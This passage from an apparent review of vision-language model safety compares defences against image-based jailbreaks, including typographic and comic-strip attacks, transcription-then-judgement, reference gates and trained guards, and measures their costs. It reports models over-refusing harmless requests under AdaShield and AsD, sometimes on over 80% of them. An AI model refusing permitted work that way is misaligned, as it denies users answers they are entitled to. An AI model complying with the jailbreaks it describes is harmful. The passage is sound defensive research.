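| LLaVA-1.6 | 99.1% | 1.7% | 0.2 |
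| DeepSeek's VLM | 98.6% | 7.8% | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 19.8% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.5% | 34.3% | 1.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.8% | 43.5% | 1.5 |

Claude looks more than twice as good as GPT-4o at spotting danger, but it also intervened needlessly in 5.2% of the safe scenes, compared with 1.2% for GPT-4o. The last column, calculated from the other two, is a standard measure from signal detection theory that separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to raise an alarm:

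d′ = z(S) + z(U)

S and U are the shares of safe and unsafe scenes that a model handled correctly, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that responds the same way to both kinds of scene has a d′ of 0, however cautious it is.

By this measure, the three commercial models told safe scenes from unsafe ones about equally well, but Claude intervened more readily. With its threshold for intervening set midway, GPT-4o would have handled about 76% of each kind of scene correctly. This calculation assumes that a model's evidence of danger follows a bell curve with the same spread in both kinds of scene. GPT-4o's figure also depends heavily on the seven or so safe scenes it got wrong, so small differences in d′ are not meaningful.

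The accuracies don't show how many failures came from misreading the scene and how many from seeing the danger and helping anyway. But Zhou and colleagues found that explicit reasoning about safety raised the models' average accuracy, though it also made them over-sensitive in safe scenes. The gain suggests that the models had been picking up some signs of danger without acting on them. The reasoning may also have helped them interpret the scene, so some of the original failures could still have come from misreading.

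Vision was a larger obstacle in the robot tasks. Claude handled only 13.4% of the unsafe scenes correctly, and GPT-4o only 3.9%. Zhou and colleagues attribute these failures to both imprecise vision and poor judgement of the situation. They also found that open models sometimes ignored crucial clues in the image. Splitting the work among several model instances, so that each had a simpler job, raised average accuracy for almost every model, but they still made many mistakes in the robot tasks.

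All of these models are old now. *MCBench* (2026) extends the paired design to models that also take sound and speech, where the danger may depend on combining all three kinds of input.

MSSBench contains no jailbreak attempts. Its users mean no harm, and models typically fail by omitting a warning. The benchmark therefore tests whether models recognise danger, which the rival view requires, but not whether they still recognise it when someone is trying to stop them. Better recognition does not always make a model harder to jailbreak. In Lou and colleagues' tests, Kimi-VL-Thinking was better than its base model at spotting danger but easier to jailbreak.

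### Reading and judging before answering

A defence can use image understanding directly by changing the order in which a model works. Song and colleagues, who found that text jailbreaks worked best in images that were hard but possible to read, had the models transcribe the text, judge whether the transcription was harmful, and only then answer or refuse. They write the process as a product of three steps:

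P(R, S, T | I) = P(T | I) × P(S | T) × P(R | S, T)

I is the image, T the transcription, S the safety judgement and R the reply. In this formula the judgement depends only on the transcription, so the model judges plain text, the kind of input used in most of its safety training.

On Qwen3-VL, the attack success rate (ASR) on these coarse images fell from about 67% to 4%. The weights and images were unchanged, and the model could already read nearly all of the text, so almost all of the fall must have come from c, the share of understood requests that it complied with. The model could recognise the harm, but when it answered directly it either did not do so or did not act on it.

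It is less clear that transcription made the procedure work. The procedure also includes an instruction to look for harm and refuse if there is any, which might have worked on its own. Song and colleagues varied the size of the images and the framing of the requests, but they did not report testing the safety check alone. Such a test would show whether the models needed help reading the images or only an instruction to check for harm.

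The defence's main drawback was extra computation, since replies became 102% longer on average. On 300 harmless questions about documents, none of the three models tested refused anything, and their scores rose, from 0.39 to 0.55 on Qwen3-VL-235B and from 0.21 to 0.36 on GPT-4.1. The scores measure how closely an answer matches a reference text, so some of the gain may reflect tidier answers rather than better reading. Ordinary documents are also an easy test of over-refusal, and harmless questions that sound dangerous would be a harder one.

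This defence works best when the harmful content can be transcribed. It would do little against a technical drawing with no text. Song and colleagues leave open whether it generalises to attacks that need abstract visual reasoning.

Hou and colleagues tried something similar in image editors, covering marks and arrows as well as writing. They had the VLM inside the editor first work out what the edited picture would be and whether it would be acceptable. In a small test that mixed harmful and harmless instructions, the VLM caught 75% of the attacks when it reasoned in words first and about half when it had to answer immediately, which was close to guessing.

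The VLM was the same in both conditions, so the difference came from how it used the visual information. It still made many mistakes. Its area under the ROC curve, which measures how well it separated harmful from harmless images, was 75.7%, where 50% is guessing. If the detector gave only yes or no answers, that score is the average of its success rates on harmful and harmless images, and the detector would have wrongly flagged about 24% of the harmless ones.

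The complete defence did worse than the detector's 75% suggests. On the full benchmark, it lowered ASR on a locally run version of Qwen-Image-Edit from 100% to 66.9%, stopping about a third of the attacks. The detection test used a tenth of the attack images, but chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference. With the defence in place, ASR ranged from 8.1% to 100% depending on the type of harm. Hou and colleagues say that the defence was weakest against fabricated or misleading information, which often requires up-to-date knowledge of the world to recognise. For example, a model can correctly identify what an edit would change in a news photograph while failing to detect that the result would be false.

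### Checking what a request refers to

A model can't interpret many requests about images until it works out what they refer to. For example, "Summarise the highlighted part" is harmless or harmful depending on the highlighted text. A filter that judges a screenshot as a whole may miss one harmful line among many harmless ones.

Oaphy, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *COMIC*, describe a separate gate that resolves the reference before the VLM sees the request. It works as follows:

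1. It identifies the operation, such as translating or summarising, and the kind of thing the request refers to.
2. It lists candidate targets in the image, using text-recognition software for writing and an object detector for everything else.
3. It ranks the candidates by how well they fit the request and keeps the best five.
4. It estimates the risk of carrying out the operation on each of the five.
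5. It forwards the request only if the highest of these risks is below a threshold and the evidence from the image is reliable enough.

In symbols, the gate forwards a request when

max(r₁, …, r₅) < τ_risk and q ≥ τ_quality

where r is the risk for each candidate and q combines signals such as the confidence of the text recognition and how clearly the best candidate stands out. Using the maximum means that one plausible harmful reading is enough to block the request, and the second condition means that the gate also blocks what it can't read.

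On FigStep's typographic images, the reported ASR fell from 58.58% to 0.08% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 24.01% to 0.11% on Qwen-VL. On a broader set of attacks, it was about 3% on all four VLMs tested. The FigStep test had 500 images, so one success would give an ASR of 0.2%. The paper does not explain its lower rates, which could be averages over repeated runs. The results are also limited to four early VLMs and to attacks that were not designed to get past this gate.

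The reported failures are better evidence on the rival view than the success rates are. Oaphy and colleagues list three kinds of failure. The gate can miss small, stylised or faint text, choose the wrong target in a crowded image with several plausible ones, or overlook harm spread over several regions that look innocent separately. Better reading would help with the first and better reasoning with the other two, so image understanding limits how well this defence works.

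A filter's effectiveness depends most on how well it understands images compared with the model it protects. If it reads them less well, it can let through text that the model will understand. Conventional text-recognition software, for example, read much less of Song and colleagues' coarse images than Qwen3-VL did. COMIC's quality threshold is meant to stop such text by blocking unclear images, but it will also block harmless blurry ones. If developers improve a model's vision and leave its filter unchanged, they either let attackers use text that only the model can read or refuse more harmless images. Upgrading the filter along with the model would avoid this problem.

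### Training a guard to combine picture and request

The guards described so far use existing vision models. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a guard, JudiAct, to reason about how an image affects the safety of a request. JudiAct, which is built on Qwen3-VL-4B, first writes down what the input establishes, without access to the safety rules. It then states what condition any help depends on and how the rules apply, and checks these notes against the original image and request before choosing an action.

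Part of the training data consists of groups of four cases that cross two images with two requests. In one group, the images show a damaged lifting sling and another part of a sling with no visible damage, and the requests are about lifting a load and about an unloaded lesson. If f is 1 when the combination of image and request is visibly risky and 0 when it isn't, the interaction is

Δ = (f_damaged,lift − f_damaged,lesson) − (f_other,lift − f_other,lesson)

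Here Δ = (1 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 1. A guard that flagged every damaged sling, or every request to lift something, would score 0. To score 1, it has to combine the image with the request. The design is therefore much better than a single dangerous image at showing whether a model used the picture.

On a measure that weights each label equally, JudiAct scored 52.74% for these combined risks, while the untrained Qwen3-VL-4B scored 5.97%. The untrained model may have scored so low because it didn't understand how to use the labels, so the gap probably overstates the gain in judgement. The attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench fell from 40.78% to 25.30%.

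He and colleagues kept the image encoder frozen and trained only a small set of added weights in the language model, so the gain came from better use of the encoder's output. The model still became better at understanding images, because it reasoned better about them, and it also became safer, as the rival view predicts. But the training was aimed at safety, so the result gives no reason to expect the same benefit from training a model to solve geometry problems.

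Besides allowing or refusing a request, JudiAct can call for a helpful answer with a warning, or for a check of some missing fact. For example, if someone asks for the lift and the image shows flames, the useful reply warns about the fire and describes a safe way out. A refusal would be almost as unhelpful as directions to the lift. Of the 2,371 requests in the test set, 32% called for one of these middle options, which a simple choice between helping and refusing would leave out. The researchers chose the test cases, so this share doesn't measure how common such requests are in ordinary use.

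### Measuring what a defence costs

A defence involves a trade-off if it lowers ASR at the price of visual ability or of more over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. With 0 for the model before the defence and 1 for the model after it, the quantities to compare are:

benefit = ASR₀ − ASR₁

loss of ability = V₀ − V₁

rise in over-refusal = R₁ − R₀

V is a score on harmless visual tasks, and R is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. A study that reports only ASR can make a useless defence look perfect, since a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero.

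In *MMJ-Bench*, Weng, Xu and colleagues (2024) were among the first to compare defences on a common set of attacks and also measure how the defences affected ordinary performance. They measured ordinary performance with MM-Vet, a test of recognition, reading, knowledge, writing, spatial awareness and mathematics, scored from 0 to 1.

Two of their defences differ in whether they retrain the model. VLGuard is a set of safety examples with images. The researchers trained each model further on these, along with 5,000 ordinary examples to keep it helpful. AdaShield-A leaves the weights unchanged and puts a warning, refined with the help of another language model, before the user's request. The table gives the MM-Vet score and, in brackets, the average ASR over three kinds of image jailbreak.

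| Model | Undefended | With VLGuard | With AdaShield-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.306 (40.0%) | 0.307 (0%) | 0.152 (0.4%) |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.305 (31.2%) | 0.333 (0%) | 0.372 (1.2%) |
| Qwen-VL | 0.492 (26.7%) | 0.504 (22.2%) | 0.495 (0.6%) |
| MiniGPT-4 7B | 0.227 (13.5%) | 0.202 (3.0%) | 0.203 (2.5%) |

On LLaVA-1.5, AdaShield-A and VLGuard both stopped nearly every attack. AdaShield-A halved the model's MM-Vet score, while VLGuard left it unchanged, so defending this model does not require giving up half of its usefulness.

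How much a defence lowered scores also depended on the model. In tests by Weng's team, AdaShield-A had almost no effect on Qwen-VL's score and apparently raised LLaVA-1.6's by more than a fifth. That gain is doubtful, because LLaVA-1.6 scored 0.373 with no defence and 0.322 with AdaShield in Oaphy and colleagues' tests, so the 0.305 that Weng's team started from may have been unusually low. Oaphy's team also measured a fall in Qwen-VL's score, from 0.405 to 0.284. Differences in settings, or in the version of AdaShield, can evidently determine whether it appears to lower a model's score.

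Another problem with MM-Vet scores is that a refusal counts as a wrong answer, so a lower score can mean that a model understands images less well or only that it refuses more. JailGuard, one of the defences in Weng and colleagues' comparison, alters the input several times and blocks the request if the model's replies differ too much. Otherwise the model receives the original input, so JailGuard can't affect how well it understands images. The drop in Qwen-VL's score from 0.492 to 0.246 under JailGuard must therefore come from blocked questions. If those were as hard as the others, JailGuard blocked half of the MM-Vet questions, which are all harmless, and about four fifths of them on MiniGPT-4 7B.

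In COMIC, by contrast, scores rose with the gate, from 0.200 to 0.249 for MiniGPT-4 and from 0.303 to 0.321 for LLaVA-1.5. A gate that only forwards or blocks requests can't improve an answer, so the gains must come from something else, such as random variation between runs or differences in scoring. An unexplained rise of that size could hide a real loss. The safest reading is that the gate did no great damage to performance on ordinary questions. It was also quick, adding 0.24 to 0.65 seconds per request.

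### Refusing harmless requests

Few MM-Vet questions sound dangerous, so a defence could make a model refuse harmless chemistry questions without changing its score. Tan and colleagues tested for such refusals more directly by making comic strips from 100 harmless requests on the same sensitive topics as their harmful strips. They counted a request as refused if the model refused any of its comic versions.

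Without a defence, the 20 models refused between 0% and 25% of the harmless requests in comics. Two defences, AdaShield and AsD, made most of the models harder to jailbreak but also much more likely to refuse harmless requests. On five models, refusals rose by more than 80%, which must mean percentage points because two of the five had refused nothing before.

One of those two is the version of Qwen3-VL-235B that answers without writing out its reasoning. Its ASR on the comics was 86% before the defences, which cut it by more than four fifths. But the model also went from refusing none of the harmless requests to refusing at least one version of over 80% of them. Most of the change looks like a lower threshold for refusing, with little sign that the model became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Counting a request as refused after a single refusal overstates how often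 a user who asks only once would be refused.

The third defence prompted the model to review its own reply and rewrite it if it was harmful. This hardly affected harmless requests, and sometimes reduced refusals, but it lowered ASR only modestly on most models. Song and colleagues had more success with a procedure in which the model judges the request before it answers. A model may be less likely to judge a reply harmful once it has written it, but the two studies also used different attacks and mostly different models, so the order of the steps may not explain the difference.

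Tan and colleagues found that larger models in a family generally refused fewer harmless requests than smaller ones, as we would expect if they understood the requests better. But models that write out their reasoning often refused more. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-235B refused 10% of the harmless comics, while the ordinary version refused none. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 28% of requests when they were typed and 35% to 49% when they were written over an unrelated picture. For the 72B model, refusals fell from 34% when requests were typed to 15% or less when they were written over a picture. Better reading might explain the difference between the two sizes, but so might different safety training.

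Judging errors can also lead to over-refusal. People checked 1,435 replies to ten of the harmless requests and found 45 that were harmful, while the automatic judges flagged 352. The judges also missed 42% of the harmful replies, so only about 26 of their 352 flags were correct. Training a model to avoid whatever these judges flagged would mostly teach it to refuse harmless requests.

### Why one costly defence does not prove a conflict

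If capability and safety must conflict, no defence can bring ASR below a certain level without some loss of visual ability or some rise in over-refusal. A single defence with these drawbacks can't establish this, because a better one may exist. AdaShield-A protected LLaVA-1.5 but lowered its measured ability, while VLGuard avoided that loss on the same attacks and the same measure of ability.

A defended model can score lower without losing any image understanding. Removing AdaShield's warning or JailGuard's filter restores the original model exactly. These defences can make the model refuse a request it is able to answer, or block the request. This matters to users whose harmless questions go unanswered, but it gives developers no reason to build a model with weaker image understanding.

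The signal detection measure d′ helps explain why some defences make a model refuse many more harmless requests than others do. A warning that lowers the model's threshold for refusing makes it refuse more requests of both kinds, harmful and harmless. Training or reasoning that helps the model distinguish the two raises d′, so it can refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. Better image understanding could help in this way whenever the difference between a harmful request and a harmless one is visible in the image.

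However, tests of defences with few drawbacks show less than they seem to. VLGuard reduced LLaVA-1.5's ASR to zero on a fixed set of attacks, but it lowered Qwen-VL's average ASR only from 26.7% to 22.2%. Weng and colleagues found no defence that worked well on every model. Attackers who know about a defence can also change their methods, and stopping them may have greater drawbacks than any of these tests suggest.

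Some of the conflict would remain even with perfect vision. The annotators who labelled He's examples initially agreed on the right action in only 85.51% of cases, although they had the same images and rules. In other cases, the image and text don't contain the answer. A photograph of a front-door lock with a question about opening it without a key could come from the owner or a burglar. Even a model that understands every detail of the lock can't tell which, so the developer has to decide how many owners to turn away.
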